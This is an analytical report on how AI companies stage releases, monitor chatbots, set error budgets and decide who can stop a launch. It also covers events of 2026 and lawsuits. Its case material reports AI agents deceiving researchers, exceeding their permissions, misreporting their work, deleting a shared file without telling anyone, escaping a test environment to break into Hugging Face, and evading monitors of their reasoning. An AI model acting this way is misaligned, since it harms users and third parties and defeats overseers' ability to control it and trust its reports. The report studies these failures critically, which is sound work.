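The size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers estimated each side's abilities using a panel of language models instead of human experts. They also assume that the AI company's payoff includes the defender's welfare, minus losses from delay. A company that cared only about revenue would choose a shorter head start. Defenders also lose their head start if an attacker poses as a defender or steals a defender's password.

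### A staged rollout in numbers

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users who each have one conversation a week, and a new version encourages users' delusions in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. If the company gives the new version to 1% of users, the first week will produce about 1,200 cases, compared with 120,000 if it gives the new version to everyone.

The smaller number is a great improvement, but the company learns nothing from the 1,200 cases unless it finds some of them. If it audits 12,000 of the 12 million trial conversations at random, it has a 30% chance of finding none:

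(1 − 0.0001)^12,000 ≈ 0.30

If it audits 120,000, the chance of finding none falls to about six in a million. Finding a case still doesn't show that the new version is worse, because the old one may have had the same fault. In the table, the old version is assumed to have misbehaved half as often.

| Conversations audited | Cases expected at the old rate | Cases expected at the new rate |
|---|---|---|
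| 12,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 120,000 | 6 | 12 |
| 1.2 million | 60 | 120 |

With 120,000 audited conversations, the company might treat nine or more cases as a warning. It would then get a false alarm about 15% of the time when the rate had not changed, and would miss a real doubling about as often. With 1.2 million, both errors would almost never happen. The company therefore has to audit a tenth of the trial conversations to detect a large change in a rare problem.

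Stages also have to last long enough for the company to find faults before it expands the release. Suppose it moves from 1% of users to 10% and then to everyone, spending a week at each stage. If it finds the fault after one week, there have been 1,200 cases, compared with 133,200 if it takes three weeks. OpenAI's rollout in April 2025 took only two days, so its stages gave users little protection.

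Some harms take far longer than a week to appear. Emotional dependence may develop over months, and few companies would limit a launch to 1% of users for that long. A company can instead leave a random 1% of users on the old version after the launch and keep comparing the two groups. This makes slow harms easier to recognise, but it doesn't protect the other 99%.

### Can monitoring keep up?

Companies can watch a small trial closely, but the number of conversations they need to review grows with the number of users. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny OpenAI team has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content.

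Simple arithmetic makes the report plausible. In late 2025, Gizmodo reported OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide. Even if reviewers spent only one minute on each person, which is very little time to understand a long conversation, they would need about 17,000 hours a week, or more than 400 full-time staff.

Software must therefore do most of the monitoring. Sloss (2017), in *Tenets of SRE*, a guide to how Google keeps its services running, goes further and calls a monitoring system "fundamentally flawed" if a person has to read an email and decide whether it calls for action. Sloss argues that software should interpret the data and notify people only when they need to act. This rule suits a server that has stopped responding, but it is harder to apply to a message about killing someone, which could be part of a novel, a joke or a plan.

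If an automated filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, then 1.2 billion conversations a week produce 1.2 million false alarms. Checking them at two minutes each would take 1,000 full-time reviewers. Ten would be enough during a 1% rollout. A company could therefore expand the rollout only when its reviewers had cleared the previous week's alarms. It would then have to hire reviewers or improve the filter to grow.

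In an October 2025 user safety document, OpenAI wrote that its system and trained reviewers look for possible signs of serious self-harm by teenagers and that it may notify their parents in rare cases. A year later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a report that found these alerts were not working as intended. In December 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also show warnings within a conversation and temporarily pause accounts when the risk of violence escalated. Unlike an alert that reviewers read days later, a pause could give them time to catch up.

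A prompt alert helps only if the company makes the right decision about it. Mother Jones (2026) reports on lawsuits by victims of the massacre at Tumbler Ridge, who allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning an attack and decided not to warn the authorities after "a contentious internal debate". No court has tested that claim yet. OpenAI said that after learning of an earlier shooting at Florida State University, it identified an account it believed to be the suspect's and gave the information to the police. Florida has opened a criminal investigation, and OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

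Closer monitoring also means less privacy. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Looking for users in danger is a different purpose, but it also requires strangers to read private conversations. If users expect this, those who most need help may become less candid, and the company would then learn less from real use.

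### Rollback, bounties and incident reviews

Google has found that changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of its outages, so undoing the latest change is often a good first response. Sloss reports that engineers who follow a written plan restore a service about three times as fast as those who improvise. A chatbot company can prepare by keeping the old version ready to run and deciding in advance which results would make it switch back.

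Rolling back an update is less complete for a chatbot than for a website. The earlier version may have its own faults, as GPT-4o's did. Notes that the faulty version saved about users may also remain. Unless the company finds and removes them, the restored model will read them in later conversations and may continue some of the faulty version's mistakes.

A bug bounty lets a company get help from more people than it could employ and pay only for results. But under the bounty rules for conventional software, staff usually must be able to reproduce the flaw. If a prompt works only 1% of the time, they may reject a valid report unless they repeat the prompt hundreds of times or accept a recording as evidence. Bounties also suit security better than safety, since most programmes wouldn't pay someone for noticing that a chatbot has become too agreeable.

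Reports help only if the company takes them seriously. According to The Straits Times, independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI, and the company at first dismissed them. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report.

After a failure, a company can publish a review of what went wrong. Google's engineers write such reviews without blaming individuals, so that people have less reason to hide their mistakes. Publishing the review also lets rivals learn from the failure. Any developer who read OpenAI's account of the April update could add a sycophancy test without first releasing a sycophantic model.

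However, the company decides what to include. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of its hacking abilities. OpenAI's technical report explained why its safeguards had failed and how it would prevent a repeat. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the report contained few new details and, unlike a parallel report by METR and Redwood Research, quoted almost none of the model's reasoning. Readers could see what was missing only because outsiders had investigated the same incident.

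### Error budgets

Google's *Embracing Risk* explains the conflict behind the company's well-known method for deciding when a service is reliable enough to keep changing. Google judges product developers mainly on how quickly they release new features, and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails. The developers therefore want to release and the engineers want to wait, and the outcome may depend on who negotiates better.

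Both sides can settle the argument in advance by agreeing on an error budget. They set a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to an online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 may fail. While failures stay below 1,000, the team can release updates every day. Once failures exceed that limit, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target.

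Developers then have their own reason to be careful, because a bad release can use up the budget for the next one. Suppose an update to this game breaks 10% of requests for a day. If everyone has the update, about 3,600 requests fail, which is more than three times the four-week budget. Only about 36 fail if the team is using a staged rollout and has released the update to 1% of users.

The method also stops engineers from demanding perfection. Google treats the target as both a minimum and a maximum, because if a service does much better than its target, its engineers have probably missed chances to add features. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target for the site than for its business products, since YouTube was growing quickly and needed to change often.

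The rule is hardest to follow after the worst failures. If one outage uses up a month's budget in a day, the team would have to stop releasing for a month. Google Cloud (2018) concedes that this "may not be acceptable" and suggests at least releasing much less often while the team fixes the causes. Google's *Implementing SLOs* adds that error budgets work only if everyone with a stake in the service approves the target and the organisation has committed to using it in decisions. A company also has to decide who may order a halt. Thurgood's policy sends disputes to the chief technology officer.

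### A budget for misbehaviour

A chatbot company could set a similar allowance for a defined kind of bad behaviour. Suppose it allows the chatbot to falsely claim to have finished a task in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Every four weeks it audits a random sample of a million conversations, so it expects about 100 cases if the chatbot is exactly at the limit. To allow for chance, it stops new releases when it finds more than 120. A chatbot at the limit would then trigger a halt about 2% of the time, while one 50% over the limit would trigger it more than 99% of the time.

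A website can count its failed requests automatically, but a chatbot company needs a grader to recognise misbehaviour, and a team that wants to keep releasing has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Thurgood's policy addresses a similar problem by requiring a team to work on reliability if its service met its target only because the team wrongly excluded errors. A chatbot company could have people outside the product team define misbehaviour and check a sample of the grader's decisions.

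Halting releases may also help a chatbot less than a conventional service, where new changes cause most outages. A chatbot can misbehave more often without any release because people start asking for different things, and a freeze would then keep the misbehaving version in use. The company would need to combine the freeze with a rollback or a repair. It would also have to think harder about exempting security fixes, since a new filter or a round of training can change how the chatbot responds to ordinary users.

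Error budgets suit failures that are frequent, minor and roughly equal, such as a page that loads on the second try, but severe harms are rare and unequal. With 1.2 billion conversations a week, a budget of one severe failure per ten million conversations would allow 120 a week. A stricter limit wouldn't help much, because the company would need tens of millions of conversations without a severe failure to show that it was meeting the limit, and by then the harm might already have happened.

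According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but could not take the instructions back. The Decoder notes that similar information may already be available elsewhere, so the added danger is uncertain. Even so, an allowance for failures suits such cases badly, because a company couldn't sensibly offset one of these answers against a month of good ones.

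Google's engineers recognise this limit. Sloss writes that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost everything, with exceptions such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. *Embracing Risk* compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show a profile picture with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Engineers can fix the first problem while the app keeps running, but Google considers it appropriate to shut down the whole service for the second.

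The same chapter values reliability by revenue. If a service earns $1 million, raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, so Google would not spend more than that on the improvement. This is reasonable when a failure only loses a sale. When a failure injures somebody, the calculation leaves out most of the harm, and the people harmed had no part in agreeing to the budget. For severe harms, a company would do better to set criteria that can block a launch, and to restrict or withdraw a feature after the first confirmed case.

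### Release speed and quality in ordinary software

Studies of conventional software suggest that frequent releases don't necessarily make a product worse. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh et al., 2012) compared versions of Firefox from before and after Mozilla began releasing every six weeks. With the faster releases, users didn't experience significantly more bugs after release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after users started it.

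In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2015), Mäntylä and colleagues analysed 312,502 test runs on Firefox from 2006 to 2012. They found that testing also changed under the faster schedule, with testers covering a narrower range of features but examining the riskiest ones more deeply. Mozilla also found it harder to build a large community of testers. Both studies followed one browser through one schedule change and had no similar browser on an unchanged schedule for comparison, so other changes at Mozilla may explain some of the results.

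DORA, a research programme at Google, covers far more organisations. Its annual surveys ask people who work in software how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how often changes fail and how quickly they recover. For years, teams that released most often also tended to report fewer failures, but in the 2024 survey the second-fastest group reported that 20% of its changes failed, compared with 10% for the slower group below it. The answers are self-reported, and skilled engineers and good automated tests may make a team both faster and more reliable, without the speed causing the reliability.

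Frequent releases probably help conventional software because each one can be small. If a program starts to crash after an update that changed 20 lines, engineers know where to look. A chatbot company gets some of this benefit when it changes a filter or a sentence in the system prompt, but retraining adjusts weights throughout the model, even when the company wants to correct only one behavior. The studies also measured crashes, bugs and failed changes, which engineers usually learn about quickly. They are much less useful for deciding how fast to release an application whose worst effects on users may appear weeks later.

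## Who can stop a launch, and when have they done so?

Even a company that stages its releases carefully needs someone who can stop one when the evidence turns bad. The people who want to launch and the people who are worried usually report to the same chief executive, and one side's evidence is usually more convincing than the other's.

### Why the case for launching is easier to make

Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $50 million a week, and the safety team asks for two more weeks of testing. The team thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has a fault costing $2 billion, and a 50% chance that the extra tests would find it if it exists. The expected saving is $50 million (0.05 × 0.5 × $2 billion), so the delay isn't worth the $100 million it costs. If the chance of a fault is 15%, the expected saving is $150 million and the company should wait. The product team can support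 its revenue forecast with figures from earlier launches, but nobody can tell whether the chance of a fault is 5% or 15% without running the extra tests.

Experience also seems to favour the product team. Even with a 15% chance of disaster, 17 of every 20 hurried launches turn out fine, so a safety team that judges the odds correctly will still look wrong most of the time. If the company waits and finds nothing, it has visibly lost $100 million, but if it finds and fixes a fault, nobody sees the disaster it prevented.

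### Criteria fixed before the results

When a company sets a blocking criterion, product managers and the safety team argue about the limit before testing, when neither side knows whom it will favour. For example, the company might decide that it won't release an agent that takes unauthorised actions in more than 0.5% of a given set of tasks. If the result is 0.8%, product managers can't easily argue that 0.8% was acceptable all along, and if it is 0.4%, the safety team can't demand a stricter limit.

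The criteria have to allow for chance. If a company has 20 criteria and a sound model fails each one 2% of the time by chance, the model will fail at least one about a third of the time. Managers will then get used to granting exceptions. Retesting with new prompts helps separate bad luck from a real fault, but the company should limit the number of retests in advance, because a faulty model that fails a test 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

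Fixed criteria also cover only problems that someone foresaw. In April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so its testers had only their impressions to weigh against good A/B results. Someone therefore needs authority to stop a launch over a problem that no test measures.

### Who holds the veto

If a safety lead can veto a launch, the product team has to make the case for launching, rather than the lead having to persuade the chief executive to wait. A veto works best if the lead's pay and promotion don't depend on launch dates, and if anyone who overrules the lead has to record the reasons. If colleagues blame the lead for accidents but never for lost sales, the lead may block too many launches. This is one reason Google's error budgets use a target that both sides accept.

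AI companies have tended to let senior executives make the final decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether the company's safeguards were sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI's board committee for safety and security can also delay a release until the company has addressed the committee's concerns, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

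Directors are further from sales targets than executives are, but they depend on executives for information. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases. In India in 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine containing the unreleased GPT-4 without the board's approval (Roose, New York Times, 2024). Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

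A board may also have less power than its legal authority suggests. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors lost their seats. The dispute wasn't about a particular launch, but it could make a committee hesitate to block one.

### What happened at Microsoft

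Among large software companies, Microsoft has the longest public record of trying to put security ahead of growth. In January 2002, after several damaging worms, Bill Gates wrote in a memo to all employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security." The company then took about 8,500 Windows engineers off their normal work for roughly ten weeks to take security training and search the code for flaws.

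The search missed some flaws, including the one that let the Blaster worm spread in August 2003, which was present even in Windows Server 2003, released after the review. The results look better over a longer period. In *Windows Vista One Year Vulnerability Report* (2008), Jeff Jones counted 66 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in Windows Vista during its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP. Such counts depend on how hard people look for flaws, and Jones was a Microsoft security strategist. Vista also came out more than five years after XP, partly because Microsoft had moved engineers to security work on the older system. A company that already dominated its market could accept that delay, which fits Anderson's account of software firms that win customers first and improve security later.

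The change did not last everywhere at Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key from 2016 to read email at 22 organisations, including US government departments. Microsoft couldn't establish how they had obtained the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board also found that the company had drifted away from Gates's memo, and recommended that Microsoft consider putting new cloud features aside until it had made substantial security improvements.

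Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded in May 2024 with a memo that told staff to "do security" when they faced a choice between security and another priority. The company's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses from July.

Linking executives' pay to security gives them a reason to care about harms that don't appear in quarterly revenue, but the sum at stake may be small compared with the rest of their pay. Microsoft's board cut Nadella's cash bonus for the 2024 financial year from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million at his request. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it came in shares. The effect of a pay link also depends on what the company measures, because managers gain by reporting fewer incidents if each report reduces their bonuses.

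Seventeen days after Nadella's memo set the new priority, Microsoft announced Recall, an AI feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen so the user can search them later. Outside researchers found that early versions kept text extracted from these pictures in a database that malicious software could easily read. Microsoft's own reviewers should have caught the problem, but the company postponed the launch only after the outsiders found it, days before the planned date in June 2024. Microsoft redesigned the feature and released it generally in April 2025, about ten months late.

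Evidence of wider results is mixed. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that it had nearly completed five of its programme's 28 objectives and made significant progress on 11 more. That July, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in its SharePoint software that a first patch had not fully fixed. The review board can't check whether the culture has changed, because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

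### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a stopped AI launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had been releasing models very quickly. GPT-6 Astra came out early that month, and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, followed a few weeks later (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of GPT-6 Astra, was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Customers could have expected it to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

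On Monday, September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

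The model "didn't quite meet the bar", Jain said in a statement carried by Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. For example, an agent that can't open a file it needs might give up and tell the user, but a more persistent one looks for another way in and may find a colleague's password. Persistence is a selling point because it lets an agent work for hours without help, but it also makes the agent more likely to do something unauthorised, which is harder to discover if the agent reports its work inaccurately.

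Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm, and favoured slowing deployment while research continued. Fazl Barez called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it, so that such choices don't depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, considered it one small step and called for governments to set enforceable rules.

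The timing makes it harder to draw general lessons from this decision. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. The next day, AI executives were due to meet President Trump and Altman was due to address OpenAI's developer conference. This scrutiny gave OpenAI an unusually strong reason not to release a model that it knew had become worse at staying within its permissions, so the case doesn't show whether it would have made the same decision under less scrutiny.

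### What stopping cost OpenAI

Newsday described the decision as a delay, and other outlets described it as a cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the decision. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched in October, OpenAI went without an improved Astra for 17 to 47 days.

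OpenAI also kept launching in the meantime. It documented an update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna on October 7 in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and another model from the 6.1 series on October 26 in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). With annual revenue of around $50 billion, OpenAI would have lost between $23 million and $64 million if not having the missing model had reduced its sales by 1% over those 17 to 47 days. The 1% is invented, so the true loss could be much larger or close to zero.

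The case shows that a leading company can withdraw a model days or weeks before launch and have a more capable one on sale within two months, but not that stopping a launch usually does little commercial harm. OpenAI had other models to sell, and its next one was evidently well advanced. A start-up with a single product would have had nothing to offer its customers. The full harm to OpenAI also includes the work spent on the abandoned model and any customers who chose a rival that autumn, and outsiders can't see either.

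It is also unclear how far the successor solved the problem. In early December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate at 0.8%, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the lowest rate of any model tested, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Cheating meant tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

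That example resembles the behaviour that worried OpenAI, so the low rate is encouraging. But a comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra would require that model's results on the same test. The 0.8% rate is also uncertain. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so the total may be only a few hundred runs. If there were 500 runs, 0.8% is four cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2%.

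*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the results of OpenAI's own tests, as reported in the system card. The new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Accurate reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. OpenAI may have judged that the new weakness was milder, or that other improvements outweighed it. Outsiders would need both models' scores, and the limit OpenAI applied to them, to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

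GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Both could make a measured cheating rate misleadingly low. In peralice's experiment, for example, telling Claude Fable 5.2 about a benchmark sharply reduced its cheating. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz found users' reactions mostly negative and thought the model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". If Mowshowitz's account of the reactions is right, OpenAI let safety concerns stop one model and then released another that many customers found unpleasant to use, which is some evidence that it didn't simply wait for the most appealing product.

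Researchers quoted in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) say that withholding a model from customers doesn't remove the risks of using it inside the company, where developers have often run models with important safeguards switched off.

### Dissent and outside evaluation

Criteria and vetoes work only if bad news reaches the people who apply them. An employee who reports a problem late in the schedule risks annoying colleagues or losing a promotion or job, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. Companies can reduce these risks by letting staff report anonymously, go to the board without going through their managers, and talk to outside evaluators. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps when these measures fail.

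Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, told ProPublica in 2024 that he had spent years warning colleagues about a weakness in a company product that controls who can sign in. Harris said they had feared that admitting it would endanger a large government contract. Russian hackers later exploited the weakness after breaking into government networks. Microsoft replied that protecting customers was always its highest priority.

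Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees had to agree not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the agreements.

A more serious dispute began on October 9, 2026, eleven days after the GPT-6.1 Astra announcement, when OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator, and replied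 that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both sides could be partly right. A company developing models capable of serious cyberattacks has good reason to control who receives technical details, and a researcher may break its rules while trying to get a danger assessed properly. Judging between the accounts would require knowing the exact rules, what the researchers sent and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If other researchers now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a doubtful result, OpenAI will learn less from evaluations even if the dismissals were justified. Clear written rules on what staff may share, and with whom, would protect secrets while discouraging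 researchers less.

Outside evaluators can catch what a company's own staff overlook or are reluctant to report, but they need time, access and freedom to publish. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, and outside testers usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Even with more access, they may be unable to read all the records an agent produces. Investigators used AI tools to review agents' records after one incident, but Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called those tools "super, super unreliable", Gioino reported.

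Evaluators also usually depend on the company for access to its next model, much as Common Criteria evaluators depended on sellers for their fees. Companies will be less willing to give that access to an evaluator who can delay a launch than to one who only writes a report, so a company that wants honest advice should agree with its evaluators on access and publication rules before either side sees any results.

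### Anthropic's pauses

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced several steps to slow Anthropic down. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

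Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's other research and work at rival companies continue.

The delay could have benefits that the estimate doesn't measure. Six weeks of security work could make the next model harder to steal, even if that model becomes dangerous only days later than it otherwise would have. But a delay that barely slows progress probably also hurts Anthropic less than losing six weeks of progress would, so it is weak evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

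The pause on general releases could cost more, because customers can't buy a model that Anthropic has already paid to develop. Its benefit depends on whom it keeps out. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A well-funded criminal group might steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign one, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have none of these options. In Commey's model, the share of a group still without a substitute after t years is

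exp(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which the group finds one. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After three months, 79% of the attackers and 84% of the defenders would still be without a substitute. After a year, the shares would be 39% and 50%. A long pause would then hold back defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

These rates are assumptions, and Commey is mainly concerned with whether to publish a model's weights. Unskilled criminals also have few alternatives to a popular chatbot, so a pause can keep most of them out while it lasts. That supports Anthropic's choice to end the pause when its filters improve, because filters stop unskilled users more reliably than experts. Trusted defenders could have access earlier, although Commey notes that they gain a real head start only if they deploy their protections before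 the public release and before attackers find a substitute.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

A company that stops alone loses business while its rivals keep selling, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic have made some safety promises depend on what competitors do. In 2026, many people in the industry asked for a collective slowdown instead. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 28 open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

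The proposals became more specific in November. Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

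Such rules would give a safety team a much stronger argument, since stopping would no longer mean losing the market to a rival. They would also suit companies that are already ahead. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to benefit themselves. Barez had raised a similar worry in September about who would evaluate the systems during a slowdown. Newman-Griffis told the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pauses are real changes, but each company chose its own measures and can reverse them without anyone else's consent.

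## Do lawsuits, laws and customers make caution pay?

Courts, regulators and customers can apply pressure that is harder for a company to escape than its own promises. They can make it bear more of the harm its applications cause, but this affects a launch only if the company expects to have to pay when it is deciding whether to launch. That decision may come years before any verdict.

### What the eight states allege

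On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

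The states allege that OpenAI rushed out one model after another with too little safety testing, despite whistleblowers' warnings of the dangers. They also allege that it deliberately made ChatGPT sycophantic so that people would use it more. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said that AI companies may not deceive customers "in their rush for market share" (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*).

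The suits rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies from misleading buyers about a dangerous product, so the central dispute is whether OpenAI told the truth. A state can usually seek penalties for a misleading claim without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Causation would be hard to prove because the chatbot behaves differently in each conversation and the victim may already have been ill.

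The states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want control over how OpenAI develops its models. Idaho would bar the company from testing advanced models outside secure environments, and Iowa would suspend new tests until third parties had verified the safeguards, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules for the whole industry. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the alleged events may all predate that launch, though the states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI will probably also argue that the US Constitution protects ChatGPT's answers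 as speech, and that the people harmed were in crisis before they used it.

Politics may have influenced who sued and when. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman nine days later, while its attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The allegations may still be true, but a company can't assume that it will be sued in proportion to the harm it does.

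### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over harm to people who might never have used ChatGPT. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their testing environment and broke into the site over about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. It blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

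California also argues in the complaint that governments and businesses shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. Economists call such costs externalities. To address them, the state relies on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a state act against interference with rights the whole public shares, and on its Unfair Competition Law.

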